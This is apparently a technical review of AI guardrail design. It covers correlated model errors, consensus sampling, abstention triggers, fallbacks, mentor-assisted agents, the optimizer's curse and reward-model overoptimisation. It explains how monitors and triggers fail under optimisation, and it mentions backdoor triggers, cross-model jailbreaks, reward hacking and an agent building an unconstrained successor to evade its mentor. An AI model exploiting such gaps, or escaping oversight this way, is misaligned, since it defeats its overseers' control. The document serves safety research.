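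Diversity still made complete failure much rarer. On average, a program failed on about 700 tests per million, while both programs in a randomly chosen pair failed on about 13. Adding a second program therefore made complete failure about 50 times rarer. If the failures had been independent, both programs would have failed on about 0.4 tests per million, a reduction by a factor of nearly 2,000. In some of the 13 shared failures, the two programs may have given different wrong outputs, which a comparison would catch.

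About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. Inference runs could also share errors if some theories are hard for any search to reach.

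Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they had claimed only that independence failed for the problem they tested. They wrote that N-version programming might still reach a required reliability with more versions, if engineers accounted for shared failures.

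### Errors shared by language models

Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from overlapping data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of models that both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, these pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

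Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder to build a reliable check from several of the best models available. Kim and colleagues also found that a model tends to overestimate the accuracy of weaker models when it grades their answers, because it accepts the mistakes it shares with them.

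Shared errors can greatly reduce the benefit of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A guardrail that takes a single model's warning seriously would therefore catch some problems that a majority vote would miss, but it would also have to deal with every false alarm from all 15 models.

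### Does disagreement give useful warnings?

Disagreement between models can reveal errors that a single model's own uncertainty misses. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) took answers from one language model and treated a low probability assigned by a second model as a warning of error. They scored this warning by the chance that a wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a broad test of knowledge, the second model's probabilities scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. For one pair of similar-sized models, the scores were 0.90 and 0.50. The improvement was smaller on mathematics problems.

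*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much of the error such a warning misses. Six language models imitated survey respondents from 12 countries on 60 questions, and Zerhoudi compared their average answers with real surveys. On the same kind of score, disagreement among the models scored 0.71 for predicting errors of more than ten percentage points in a single country's answers, and 0.87 for predicting errors that large in the difference between two countries. The second score was higher because all six models shared 58% of the error variance, and about two-thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi subtracted one country from another.

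Zerhoudi then used real answers from seven countries to estimate the shared error and subtract it from the results for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, while the disagreement between the models didn't change. Disagreement was also a poor guide to which results were wrong. Among the differences between countries that could be settled from the data, 63.7% were wrong by more than ten points. Handing the fifth with the most disagreement to humans reduced this only to 54.8%.

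A guardrail's harm probability is more like one country's answer than the difference between two countries' answers. The Safeguarded AI thesis suggests limiting harm relative to doing nothing. That measure is a difference, so an error that affects both options equally would cancel, but an error about the action's own effects would remain.

Disagreement can also fail to indicate error in unfamiliar situations, where a guardrail most depends on it. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, trained five copies of a world model for a simulated running robot. Disagreement among the copies had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their error when the actions resembled those in the training data, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. For two other kinds of model, disagreement remained informative across a mix of familiar and unfamiliar conditions, with correlations of 0.78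 and 0.42.

Even a strong correlation between agreement and accuracy may show only that some questions are harder than others. In *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), a group of AI advisers forecast prices. Their average error was 10.3 points when they agreed most and 21.1 when they agreed least, but assuming no change gave nearly the same errors, 9.9 and 21.2. The advisers agreed more when prices were about to move less, so their agreement was not a sign of skill.

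### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a guarantee for a system that answers only when enough models could have produced the answer. They start with k models, each of which can draw an answer at random and calculate the probability it gives to any other answer. The designer chooses s, the number of models to rely on, and R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

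1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these, divided by the average of all k.

If the algorithm hasn't accepted an answer after R rounds, it abstains.

Let U be any set of unsafe answers. Write p₍ᵢ₎(U) for the ith smallest of the models' probabilities of giving an answer in U. Theorem 5.2 states that

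$$\Pr[\text{the output is in } U] \;\le\; R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(U)$$

The risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. Step 1 draws y with a probability equal to its average probability across all k models, which cancels with the denominator in step 3. A single round therefore outputs y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give y. This is at most the average probability that the safest s models give y, so the risk of one round is at most their average risk. Running up to R rounds multiplies the risk by at most R.

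Suppose two safe models each give a particular unsafe answer with probability 0.001 and a third always gives it. Picking a model at random would produce the unsafe answer 33% of the time. With s equal to 2, the algorithm also draws that answer in 33% of rounds, but it accepts only 0.3% of those draws. Over five rounds, the probability that it outputs the unsafe answer is at most 0.005.

The theorem doesn't require anyone to know which models are safe or to define U in advance. The models don't have to be independent, and an adversary can even control the other k − s. But the theorem is only useful if the average risk of the safest s models is well below 1/R, and the algorithm doesn't establish that. Kalai and colleagues write that assuming s safe models is "neither trivial nor inherently justified". An attacker who plants a hidden trigger would have to plant it in more than k − s models,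 but some prompts that get around safety training work on many models at once, which makes the right-hand side large. It would also be large if every inference run missed the same dangerous theory.

How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. With three models, two of them safe, the overlap Δ is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. After R rounds, the chance of abstaining is at most (1 − Δ/2)ᴿ, which is about 5% for five rounds if Δ is 0.9. Because there are many ways to word the same content, even harmless models may overlap very little on long texts, and the algorithm would then nearly always abstain. Yes-or-no questions such as "is this action harmful?" avoid that problem. If s is 1, the safety bound holds with a single safe model, but a single bad one can make the algorithm abstain every time. Similarly, one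 faulty run can block every action when a guardrail uses the highest estimate.

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on images, using two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never output a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. They present this as a sanity check, since they deliberately made the bad source easy to catch. That source gave probability 1 to its own picture, which made the picture stand out. With 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so the risk adds up over repeated use.

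### How much is agreement worth?

Disagreement is much stronger evidence than agreement. If two runs have the same prior and data, a difference larger than sampling noise proves that at least one is wrong. When one run finds a dangerous theory that the others missed, the system can also check the theory's score directly. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes the same asymmetry for language models. In its example, developers first discovered that their checks had accepted a wrong translation when a second model disagreed with the original one.

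Agreement has no such check. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that a unanimously wrong panel of advisers looks exactly like a unanimously right one. Suppose developers start with a 10% belief that a dangerous plausible theory exists, and none of the five runs from the earlier example finds one. If the misses are independent, the belief should fall to 0.03%. With the common cause, it should fall only to 1.1%, and a thousand more misses would leave it there.

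To reduce that belief to one in a million, the common cause would have to occur less than about once in 110,000 cases. Showing this by experiment with 95% confidence would take about 330,000 test problems, each with a dangerous theory that the developers already knew, and in every one, at least one run would have to find the theory. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, experiments can't justify the assumption that the programs fail independently, and that subjective arguments are too weak to make it an axiom.

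## When should a system refuse to act, and what should it do instead?

When separate runs disagree, or another sign suggests the inference has gone wrong, a system can decline to act on its estimate and hand control to a fallback. The safety case for the Scientist AI similarly allows an answer that means "no prediction". A safety claim for a system with a fallback needs a trigger for the handover, a fallback that acts instead, and an argument that the combination keeps harm below the limit.

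A rough bound shows what that argument has to cover. Suppose the inference misses a danger in a fraction b of decisions, the trigger stays silent in a fraction m of those cases, and acting on the faulty estimate then causes harm with probability H. Suppose also that the trigger fires in a fraction r of all decisions, and that the fallback causes harm with probability F when it takes over. If allowed actions cause harm with probability at most C when the inference is sound, then

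$$\Pr[\text{harm}] \;\le\; C + b\,m\,H + r\,F$$

If C is one in a million, b is 1%, m is 10% and H is 50%, the middle term is 0.05%, which is 500 times C. To bring that term down to one in a million, the trigger would have to miss at most one bad case in 5,000. Confirming such a low miss rate by experiment is as impractical as the experiments were for agreement between runs. For 95% confidence, the trigger would have to catch all of about 15,000 known cases of faulty inference, and those cases would have to resemble the failures that occur in use.

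### Triggers that look for bad inference

One option is for the system to refuse to act when runs disagree. But in the earlier example of five runs with a common cause, a guardrail that acted on one run and checked it against the other four would get no warning in about a third of the cases where that run was wrong.

Effective sample size is a standard diagnostic for weighted samples. The program draws theories from q and gives each a weight w, the ratio of its prior × likelihood to its probability under q. It then calculates

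$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of samples if all the weights are the same, and is close to 1 if one sample has nearly all the weight. With the earlier q that almost omits theory 3, a batch of 1,000 samples will nearly always contain only the other two theories. Their weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum. If the batch included theory 3 once, it would fall to about 1.1. The diagnostic can therefore reveal the missing theory only after the sampler has found it.

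Calibration checks on simulated data test the algorithm instead of a single result. Developers draw a theory from the prior, simulate data from it, run the inference and repeat this many times. If the inference is right, theories that receive a weight of 20% should be true 20% of the time. This can expose an algorithm that is generally overconfident, but rare theories hardly affect the score. In 1,000 simulations, a theory with a prior of 0.01 is the true one about ten times, and a particular 300-bit theory practically never is. Developers can estimate m for dangerous theories they already know by simulating from those theories more often. None of these checks covers the case where the true theory is missing from the whole collection.

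A novelty trigger fires when the current situation is too far from anything in the data. It can be built without q, so that an error in q can't stop it from firing. But it needs a measure of distance, and a dangerous situation can still look familiar.

Other triggers fire when the system predicts a poor outcome. These are the most exposed to inference error because the prediction comes from the same posterior. If q omits the theory that predicts disaster, the predicted outcome improves and the trigger does not fire.

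### The guarantee from selective prediction

Machine-learning researchers have studied models that can abstain, an approach they call selective prediction. A selective classifier consists of a classifier f, which gives the answers, and a selection function g, which determines whether to answer. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate on those cases.

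*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Geifman and El-Yaniv, showed how to guarantee a chosen selective risk for a network that someone has already trained. As *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021) sets out the method, the user supplies a risk target r*, a permitted failure probability δ and a set of labelled examples. The algorithm then does a binary search for a selection function such that

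$$\Pr\big[R(f,g) > r^*\big] < \delta$$

where R is the selective risk. The idea is to count the errors among the accepted examples and calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. For example, if a confidence threshold accepts 3,000 examples and none is wrong, the selective risk is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. (A search that tries several thresholds needs a slightly stricter calculation for each one.)

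The guarantee could cover a guardrail with a poor q, because it doesn't require the classifier's confidence to be an accurate probability. But future cases must come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. Suppose that 1% of the accepted examples are of an unusual kind, on which the classifier is wrong 5% of the time, and that it is always right on the rest. The selective risk is then 0.05%, half the limit. A sample of 3,000 accepted examples would contain about 30 unusual ones and would have a 21% chance of showing no errors. If the unusual kind later makes up 40% of the accepted cases, the risk rises to 2%, or 20 times the limit, even though the classifier and the threshold haven't changed.

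The guarantee is also an average over many cases, so covering rare disasters takes a lot of data. Certifying a harm rate of one in a million would take about three million labelled cases, none of them harmful. Geifman and El-Yaniv treated all errors as equally bad and left separate control of false positives and false negatives to future work. A guardrail would need to control them separately, because wrongly allowing an explosion is much worse than wrongly blocking a routine action.

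### A fallback has to be safe from where the system is

In the chemical plant, the guardrail kept the valve shut because opening it had a 12.2% chance of causing harm. Suppose pressure is building behind the valve, and leaving it shut has a 30% chance of bursting the vessel. Blocking the action then more than doubles the risk. Comparing the two options would help, but the 30% would also come from q and could be wrong for the same reason as the 12.2%, so a good fallback needs its own safety argument.

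Robotics engineers have long built systems around this idea. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes two common designs. Runtime assurance pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified one, and switches to the simpler one when a monitor finds that the safety conditions are at risk. The Simplex architecture is a well-known example. Shielding intercepts each proposed action and either changes it as little as possible to keep it within the permitted set or replaces it.

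In both designs, the proof covers the monitor and the backup, so it doesn't depend on the capable controller being reliable. However, it applies only while the system is in a region from which the backup can keep it safe. Ramnauth and colleagues write that systems built on large AI models typically have neither a certified region of this kind nor a verified fallback with precise switching conditions. Their framework, which they used for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils at school, gives no absolute guarantee either, because social norms are hard to turn into exact constraints.

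A car's stopping distance shows why the region matters. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, a car needs 40 metres to stop. If a trigger fires 60 metres from an obstacle, braking is a safe fallback. If it fires at 30 metres, the warning is correct but braking can no longer prevent the crash. A monitor that checks only whether the car will hit something in the next second won't fire until the obstacle is 20 metres away.

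Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply this reasoning to language models that act as agents. They define a margin ℓ, which measures how far a state is from failure, and a safety value

$$V = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

The safety value V is the closest the system would come to failure if it did everything possible to avoid it. At 60 metres the car has a safety value of 20 metres. A negative value means no policy can avoid failure, so the trigger has to fire while V is still positive. The maximisation that gives V also finds the best recovery policy, so one calculation supplies both the trigger and the fallback.

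Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, ReGuard, to approximate this value in simulations. When it drove a simulated car past obstacles by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for the best general-purpose model they tried and 85.2% for a guardrail with perfect information about the simulation.

They also tested a monitor that stops the car when it predicts danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the crash, and it completed no more journeys than the unprotected agents. A recovery policy succeeded in 81.9% of runs by itself, but pairing it with this monitor barely helped, because the monitor had learned to predict danger only for the next step and fired too late for recovery. So showing that a trigger and a fallback each work separately doesn't show that they work together.

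ReGuard's own monitor shows how high m can be. It approved 99% of safe actions but also 44% of unsafe ones, because it overestimated how well its recovery policy would work. Its training also needs a simulator that reliably reports harm, which is hard to find outside games and vehicles.

Handing control to a person has similar problems. In another of Pandya and colleagues' tests, a language model simulated a human driver who followed advice only if it sounded urgent. ReGuard was given the correct action and only had to phrase it persuasively, yet 46.5% of runs ended in failure.

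### Why an agent that asks for help needs a further assumption

Several theorists have studied agents that can ask a mentor for help. The mentor may be a person or a policy that people already trust. The agent should ask less often as it learns, but still avoid disasters that the mentor would have avoided.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would (Theorem 4.1). They prove this by constructing a world with many small dangers. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the range has 1,000 sections, each with its own correct choice between two actions. The wrong choice carries a risk of catastrophe that averages 0.025%. An agent that faces a million inputs and asks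 only 100 questions knows nothing about at least 900 of the sections, so it will choose wrongly about 450,000 times. The chance of making that many mistakes without a catastrophe is about 10⁻⁴⁹.

To escape this result, an agent needs a way to draw conclusions about situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference because posteriors are hard to compute. They assume instead that if the mentor's action was right for one input, it is nearly as good for a similar input, losing at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn.

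Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and updates the weights by occasionally asking the mentor at random. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. Learning the weights limits how often the agent is wrong, and the distance rule limits how bad each mistake can be.

The algorithm's regret is how much more likely it is than the mentor to cause a catastrophe at some point. If n numbers describe each input and the algorithm runs for T steps, its regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions it asks grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, if n is 1 and T is a million, the regret is about 1% and the algorithm asks in 10% of steps. With the same T and an n of 10, which is still far too few numbers to describe real situations, the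 regret is about 52% and the algorithm asks in 72% of steps.

This theorem doesn't use a posterior, so inference errors can't undermine it. It depends instead on the measure of distance between inputs. If two almost identical gauge readings call for opposite actions, the agent will confidently copy the wrong one. Plaut and colleagues require only that some suitable way of representing inputs exists, and they suggest using existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs to supply the distance. A developer would still have to show that a particular detector is suitable.

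### Imitating a person and asking when models disagree

The theorem about the plausible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, whose agent uses Bayesian inference to predict what a human demonstrator would do. The agent gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns it. Because the models disagree, these probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

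Suppose that under one plausible model, the operator opens the valve 60% of the time in conditions like these and leaves it shut 40% of the time, while under another, the operator always leaves it shut. The agent never opens the valve, leaves it shut with probability 40%, and asks with probability 60%. But if the search misses the second model, which is the correct one, then 60% of the time the agent takes the dangerous action of opening the valve, and it never asks.

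With an exact posterior, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over the agent's whole life, is at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of available actions and w is the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. The sum is finite, so the agent must ask less and less. But for two actions, a prior weight of 0.01 and an α of 0.0004, the limit is about 7.5 × 10¹³. An agent that made one decision per second could ask every time for more than two million years without exceeding it.

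A further theorem limits how likely a bad event becomes when the imitator replaces the demonstrator. The limit depends on the same large number and falls only with the cube of a logarithm as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator. With the figures above, the limit is uninformative even for a single step unless the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below roughly 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰⁰.

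These are worst-case bounds, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether they can be improved. In their toy example, an imitator for a travel agent had about half a million models and asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. No client ever left in 20 runs. The example was small enough to compute the posterior exactly. Like the harm bound, the theorems need realizability and a small enough α, and the paper gives no general guidance on how small α must be.

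### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can do much better than its mentor, which an imitator can't, because it pursues rewards. The agent takes the world models with the most posterior weight, adding them until they cover a fraction β of the total, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. To decide whether to ask its mentor, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its posterior. It asks when the sampled mentor would beat the agent's own worst-case reward in the sampled world by more than a random margin, or when that worst-case reward is zero.

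The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For an event E, let μ be the true world model and let μ_E be a copy that behaves identically until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As with the earlier alarmist theories, the ratio of the copy's weight to that of μ stays at its initial value, c, until E happens. If β is high enough for the set to include μ_E, the worst-case reward from causing E is zero. The agent will therefore choose something else or ask the mentor. By the same martingale argument as for the plausible set, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

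$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world model (Theorem 11). For a failure probability δ of 5%, with w(μ) at 0.01 and ten extra bits to describe E, the set has to cover 99.99995% of the posterior.

The same alarmist theories that made the guardrail block everything make this agent safe. It can still act because the mentor sets precedents, and familiar events trigger no alarm. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even recognise it, if E is simple enough for one of the agent's world models to detect. But if the mentor causes E once, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it.

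The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking tends to zero, though Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either. They assume that the posterior is exact and that the collection contains a true world model, but say they cannot ensure the posterior is tractable to compute. An approximation is especially likely to drop μ_E, because μ_E fits the data no better than μ does and takes longer to describe. Without μ_E, the agent has no reason to avoid causing E.

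### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that achieves a similar result more simply. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose.

The agent normally maximises its expected reward. At each step, it calculates the value of its best policy, a weighted average of future rewards in which later ones count for less. If the value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. To see what this means, let p be the probability, according to the agent's beliefs, that every reward from now on will be −L. The value is then at most

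$$1 - (L+1)\,p$$

so the mentor takes over whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L at 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough.

A mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from it. A takeover starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and takeovers last longer as time goes on. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor is of order T^(2/3+ε) after T steps, for any ε above zero, so the share of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than that mentor tends to zero, though this can be slow. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before it, mentors still act about 70% of the time at the millionth step and about 4% of the time at the trillionth.

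The safety theorem depends on the choice of prior. Ebtekar and Cohen use a universal mixture, which includes every environment that a program can simulate, with less weight for longer programs. For any event E that a short program can detect, the mixture includes environments that match everything seen so far and give −L forever once E happens. Data gathered before E happens cannot reduce their share of the weight. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects E, and

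$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C'}$$

for a fixed constant C′, then the agent's reward-maximising policy never causes E until a mentor has done so (Corollary 6). Unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem, this has no failure probability, and the required L doesn't depend on how complicated the true environment is. The proof doesn't even use the assumption that the mixture includes the true environment, although the results about performance do.

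A larger L covers more complicated events but makes the agent more timid. The expected number of times the agent calls in a mentor because of low predicted value is finite, but the proved upper bound on that number is proportional to L. For an event that takes 30 bits to describe, L has to be more than a billion even if C′ is zero. With a 300-bit true environment and the same 1% discount, the bound is then about 2 × 10¹³ interventions. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything that its mentors couldn't.

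The mentors must also be safe when they take over from whatever state the agent has reached. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor inherits the results of other policies' earlier actions, which is the problem of the car that brakes too late. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

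The largest gap between this theorem and a working system is the posterior. The universal mixture is incomputable, so no program can calculate it exactly, however long it runs. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate it well enough to make the design practical, but they report no experiments, and the theorem doesn't cover approximations. If we knew that an approximation gave the disaster environments at least a tenth of their proper weight, making L ten times larger would restore the guarantee, just as dividing α by ten did for the plausible set. If the approximation gives them no weight, the predicted value stays high and the system never calls the mentor, however large L is.

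## What changes when the actions being checked were chosen by an optimiser?

The guardrails described so far check an action without regard to how it was chosen. In practice, an agent would search many possible actions for one with a high reward and an estimated harm low enough to pass. This search favours actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. An estimator that is accurate on average can therefore greatly underestimate the harm of the action the agent chooses.

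Suppose the agent in the chemical plant has 1,000 possible actions. A hundred of them are dangerous, and these earn the highest rewards because they run the equipment hardest. The guardrail approves every safe action and has an independent 99% chance of blocking each dangerous one, so on average it misjudges one of the 1,000 actions. An agent that picks an approved action at random will pick a dangerous one about 0.1% of the time, but an agent that picks the approved action with the highest reward will pick a dangerous one whenever the guardrail has approved any, which happens 63% of the time.

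### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have a similar problem when they estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the chosen project will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if no individual estimate is biased. With three equally good projects and independent normal errors, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations. The shortfall shrinks when the projects' true values differ, because errors then change the choice less often. It is 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 if they are three apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error in the paper.

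For a guardrail, suppose N actions have the same true harm probability h, and the estimate for action i is h + σZᵢ, where the Zᵢ are independent standard normal errors. The agent picks the lowest estimate. By symmetry, this lies as far below h, on average, as the highest lies above it. For any positive t,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i Z_i\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\ln \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ_i}\big] \;=\; \frac{\ln N}{t} + \frac{t}{2}$$

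The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N), which gives an upper limit of √(2 ln N). For 1,000 actions the limit is 3.7, and the exact value is 3.24. So the lowest estimate is on average about 3.2σ too low for 1,000 actions and about 4.9σ too low for a million, although the estimator is unbiased for any particular action.

A fixed safety margin doesn't allow for the number of actions an optimiser can choose from. Suppose the rejection threshold C is 10%, σ is one percentage point and the guardrail adds two points to every estimate. An action with a true harm probability of 11% passes only if its estimate is at least three points too low, which happens about once in 740 cases. If the agent can choose among 1,000 such actions, the chance that at least one passes is 74%. To keep the chance of wrongly allowing an action at 5%, the margin has to be 1.6σ for a single action, 3.9σ for 1,000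 and 5.3σ for a million.

The margin grows slowly because large normal errors are extremely rare, but large errors from a missing theory need not be. If q omits the theory that explains why one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the estimate for that action may be close to zero however large σ is. An agent that examines 10,000 actions will almost certainly find at least one like it, and only a margin that blocks nearly everything will help.

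The toy experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows how a good average can hide such errors. The simulated machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. With a large α, and therefore a small plausible set, across all actions the guardrail often overestimated harm, but it usually underestimated the harm of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The agent in this test chose actions at random, and one that pursued reward would choose the dangerous actions more often.

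### Does exact Bayesian inference remove the effect?

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates before choosing. If the true harm probabilities are normally distributed around a mean m with variance s², the corrected value for an estimate ĥ is

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat h - m)$$

Suppose m is 10%, and s and σ are both one percentage point. The lowest of 1,000 estimates will be about 5.4%, and the correction raises it to 7.7%, which is the true average for actions chosen this way. The correction requires knowing m, s and σ. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician whose article on the problem appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's, notes that both articles used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method can estimate such quantities from the whole collection of options.

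An exact posterior makes the correction automatically. Its average harm for an action is the expected harm given the data. If the agent's choice depends only on the same data, the choice adds no information and the expectation stays the same. This doesn't hold for q, so the agent can favour actions on which q and P differ. It can also favour dangerous actions if it has information that the guardrail lacks.

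Even with an exact posterior, the correction works only on average across theories. As in the three-theory example, a dangerous action can pass the check because the true theory has little posterior weight, and an agent that searches for reward may find many such actions.

### Bounds for one action and bounds for all actions

A guarantee about individual actions limits the chance of underestimating the harm of any action picked in advance:

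$$\Pr\big[\hat h(a) < h(a)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for each } a$$

A uniform guarantee limits the chance of underestimating the harm of any action at all:

$$\Pr\big[\hat h(a) < h(a) \text{ for some } a\big] \le \delta$$

Under the individual guarantee, the chance of error for an action chosen by search can be close to 100%. Under the uniform guarantee, it is at most δ, even if the agent sees every estimate before choosing. Guarantees about an average over actions, such as the one for selective prediction, also fail under search, because the search changes how often each action is chosen.

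Proposition 4.5, the harm bound based on the plausible set, holds for all actions simultaneously. It can fail only if the true theory drops out of the set, and whether that happens depends on the data rather than on the action under consideration. An agent could therefore compare any number of actions without increasing δ.

An approximate guardrail can lose this advantage because it has to search for the most alarming plausible theory separately for each action. If the search succeeds for 99.9% of actions, the guarantee holds only for an average action. An agent that compares 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of encountering at least one for which the search failed.

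Dividing δ by the number of actions turns a guarantee about each action into one that holds for all of them at once, but there can be an enormous number of actions. If each plan counts as an action, an agent that makes 20 decisions with ten options each has 10²⁰ to choose from. With δ at 5%, the margin would have to be about 9.6σ. That calculation also assumes that errors follow the normal curve down to probabilities of about 5 in 10²², which no experiment could confirm.

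### Over-optimisation of reward models

Researchers have studied this kind of selection most closely in reward models. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the optimisation goes too far, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls.

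Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised against each proxy using best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

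If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha_1 - \beta_1 d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha_2 - \beta_2 \ln d)$$

where the αs and βs are positive constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results for n up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

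The fall in gold score is worse than the optimizer's curse predicts. If the proxy's errors were normal and independent of the true quality, the correction formula above would apply, and a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score. Optimisation would improve the answers by less than the proxy score indicated, but it would not make them worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must break these assumptions or that some other effect is involved. The calculated margins may therefore be too small for real estimators.

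A larger and more recent experiment, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), measured how much training data helps. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). Each proxy was tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. The best achievable gold score grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth in proportion to √M fitted much worse, at 80.3%. More data improves the proxy, but each further improvement requires a much larger increase in data.

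### Ensembles of reward models

Using several estimators can greatly reduce the selection effect if their errors are independent. Suppose a guardrail scores 1,000 equally harmful actions, using the highest of five estimates for each, and every estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The lowest of the 1,000 scores is about 0.75σ below the truth, compared with 3.2σ for a single estimator. If the five estimators share half of their error variance, the lowest score is about 1.9σ below the truth.

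In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested such pessimism with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five rewards, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. They labelled the data with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and, in some tests, reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

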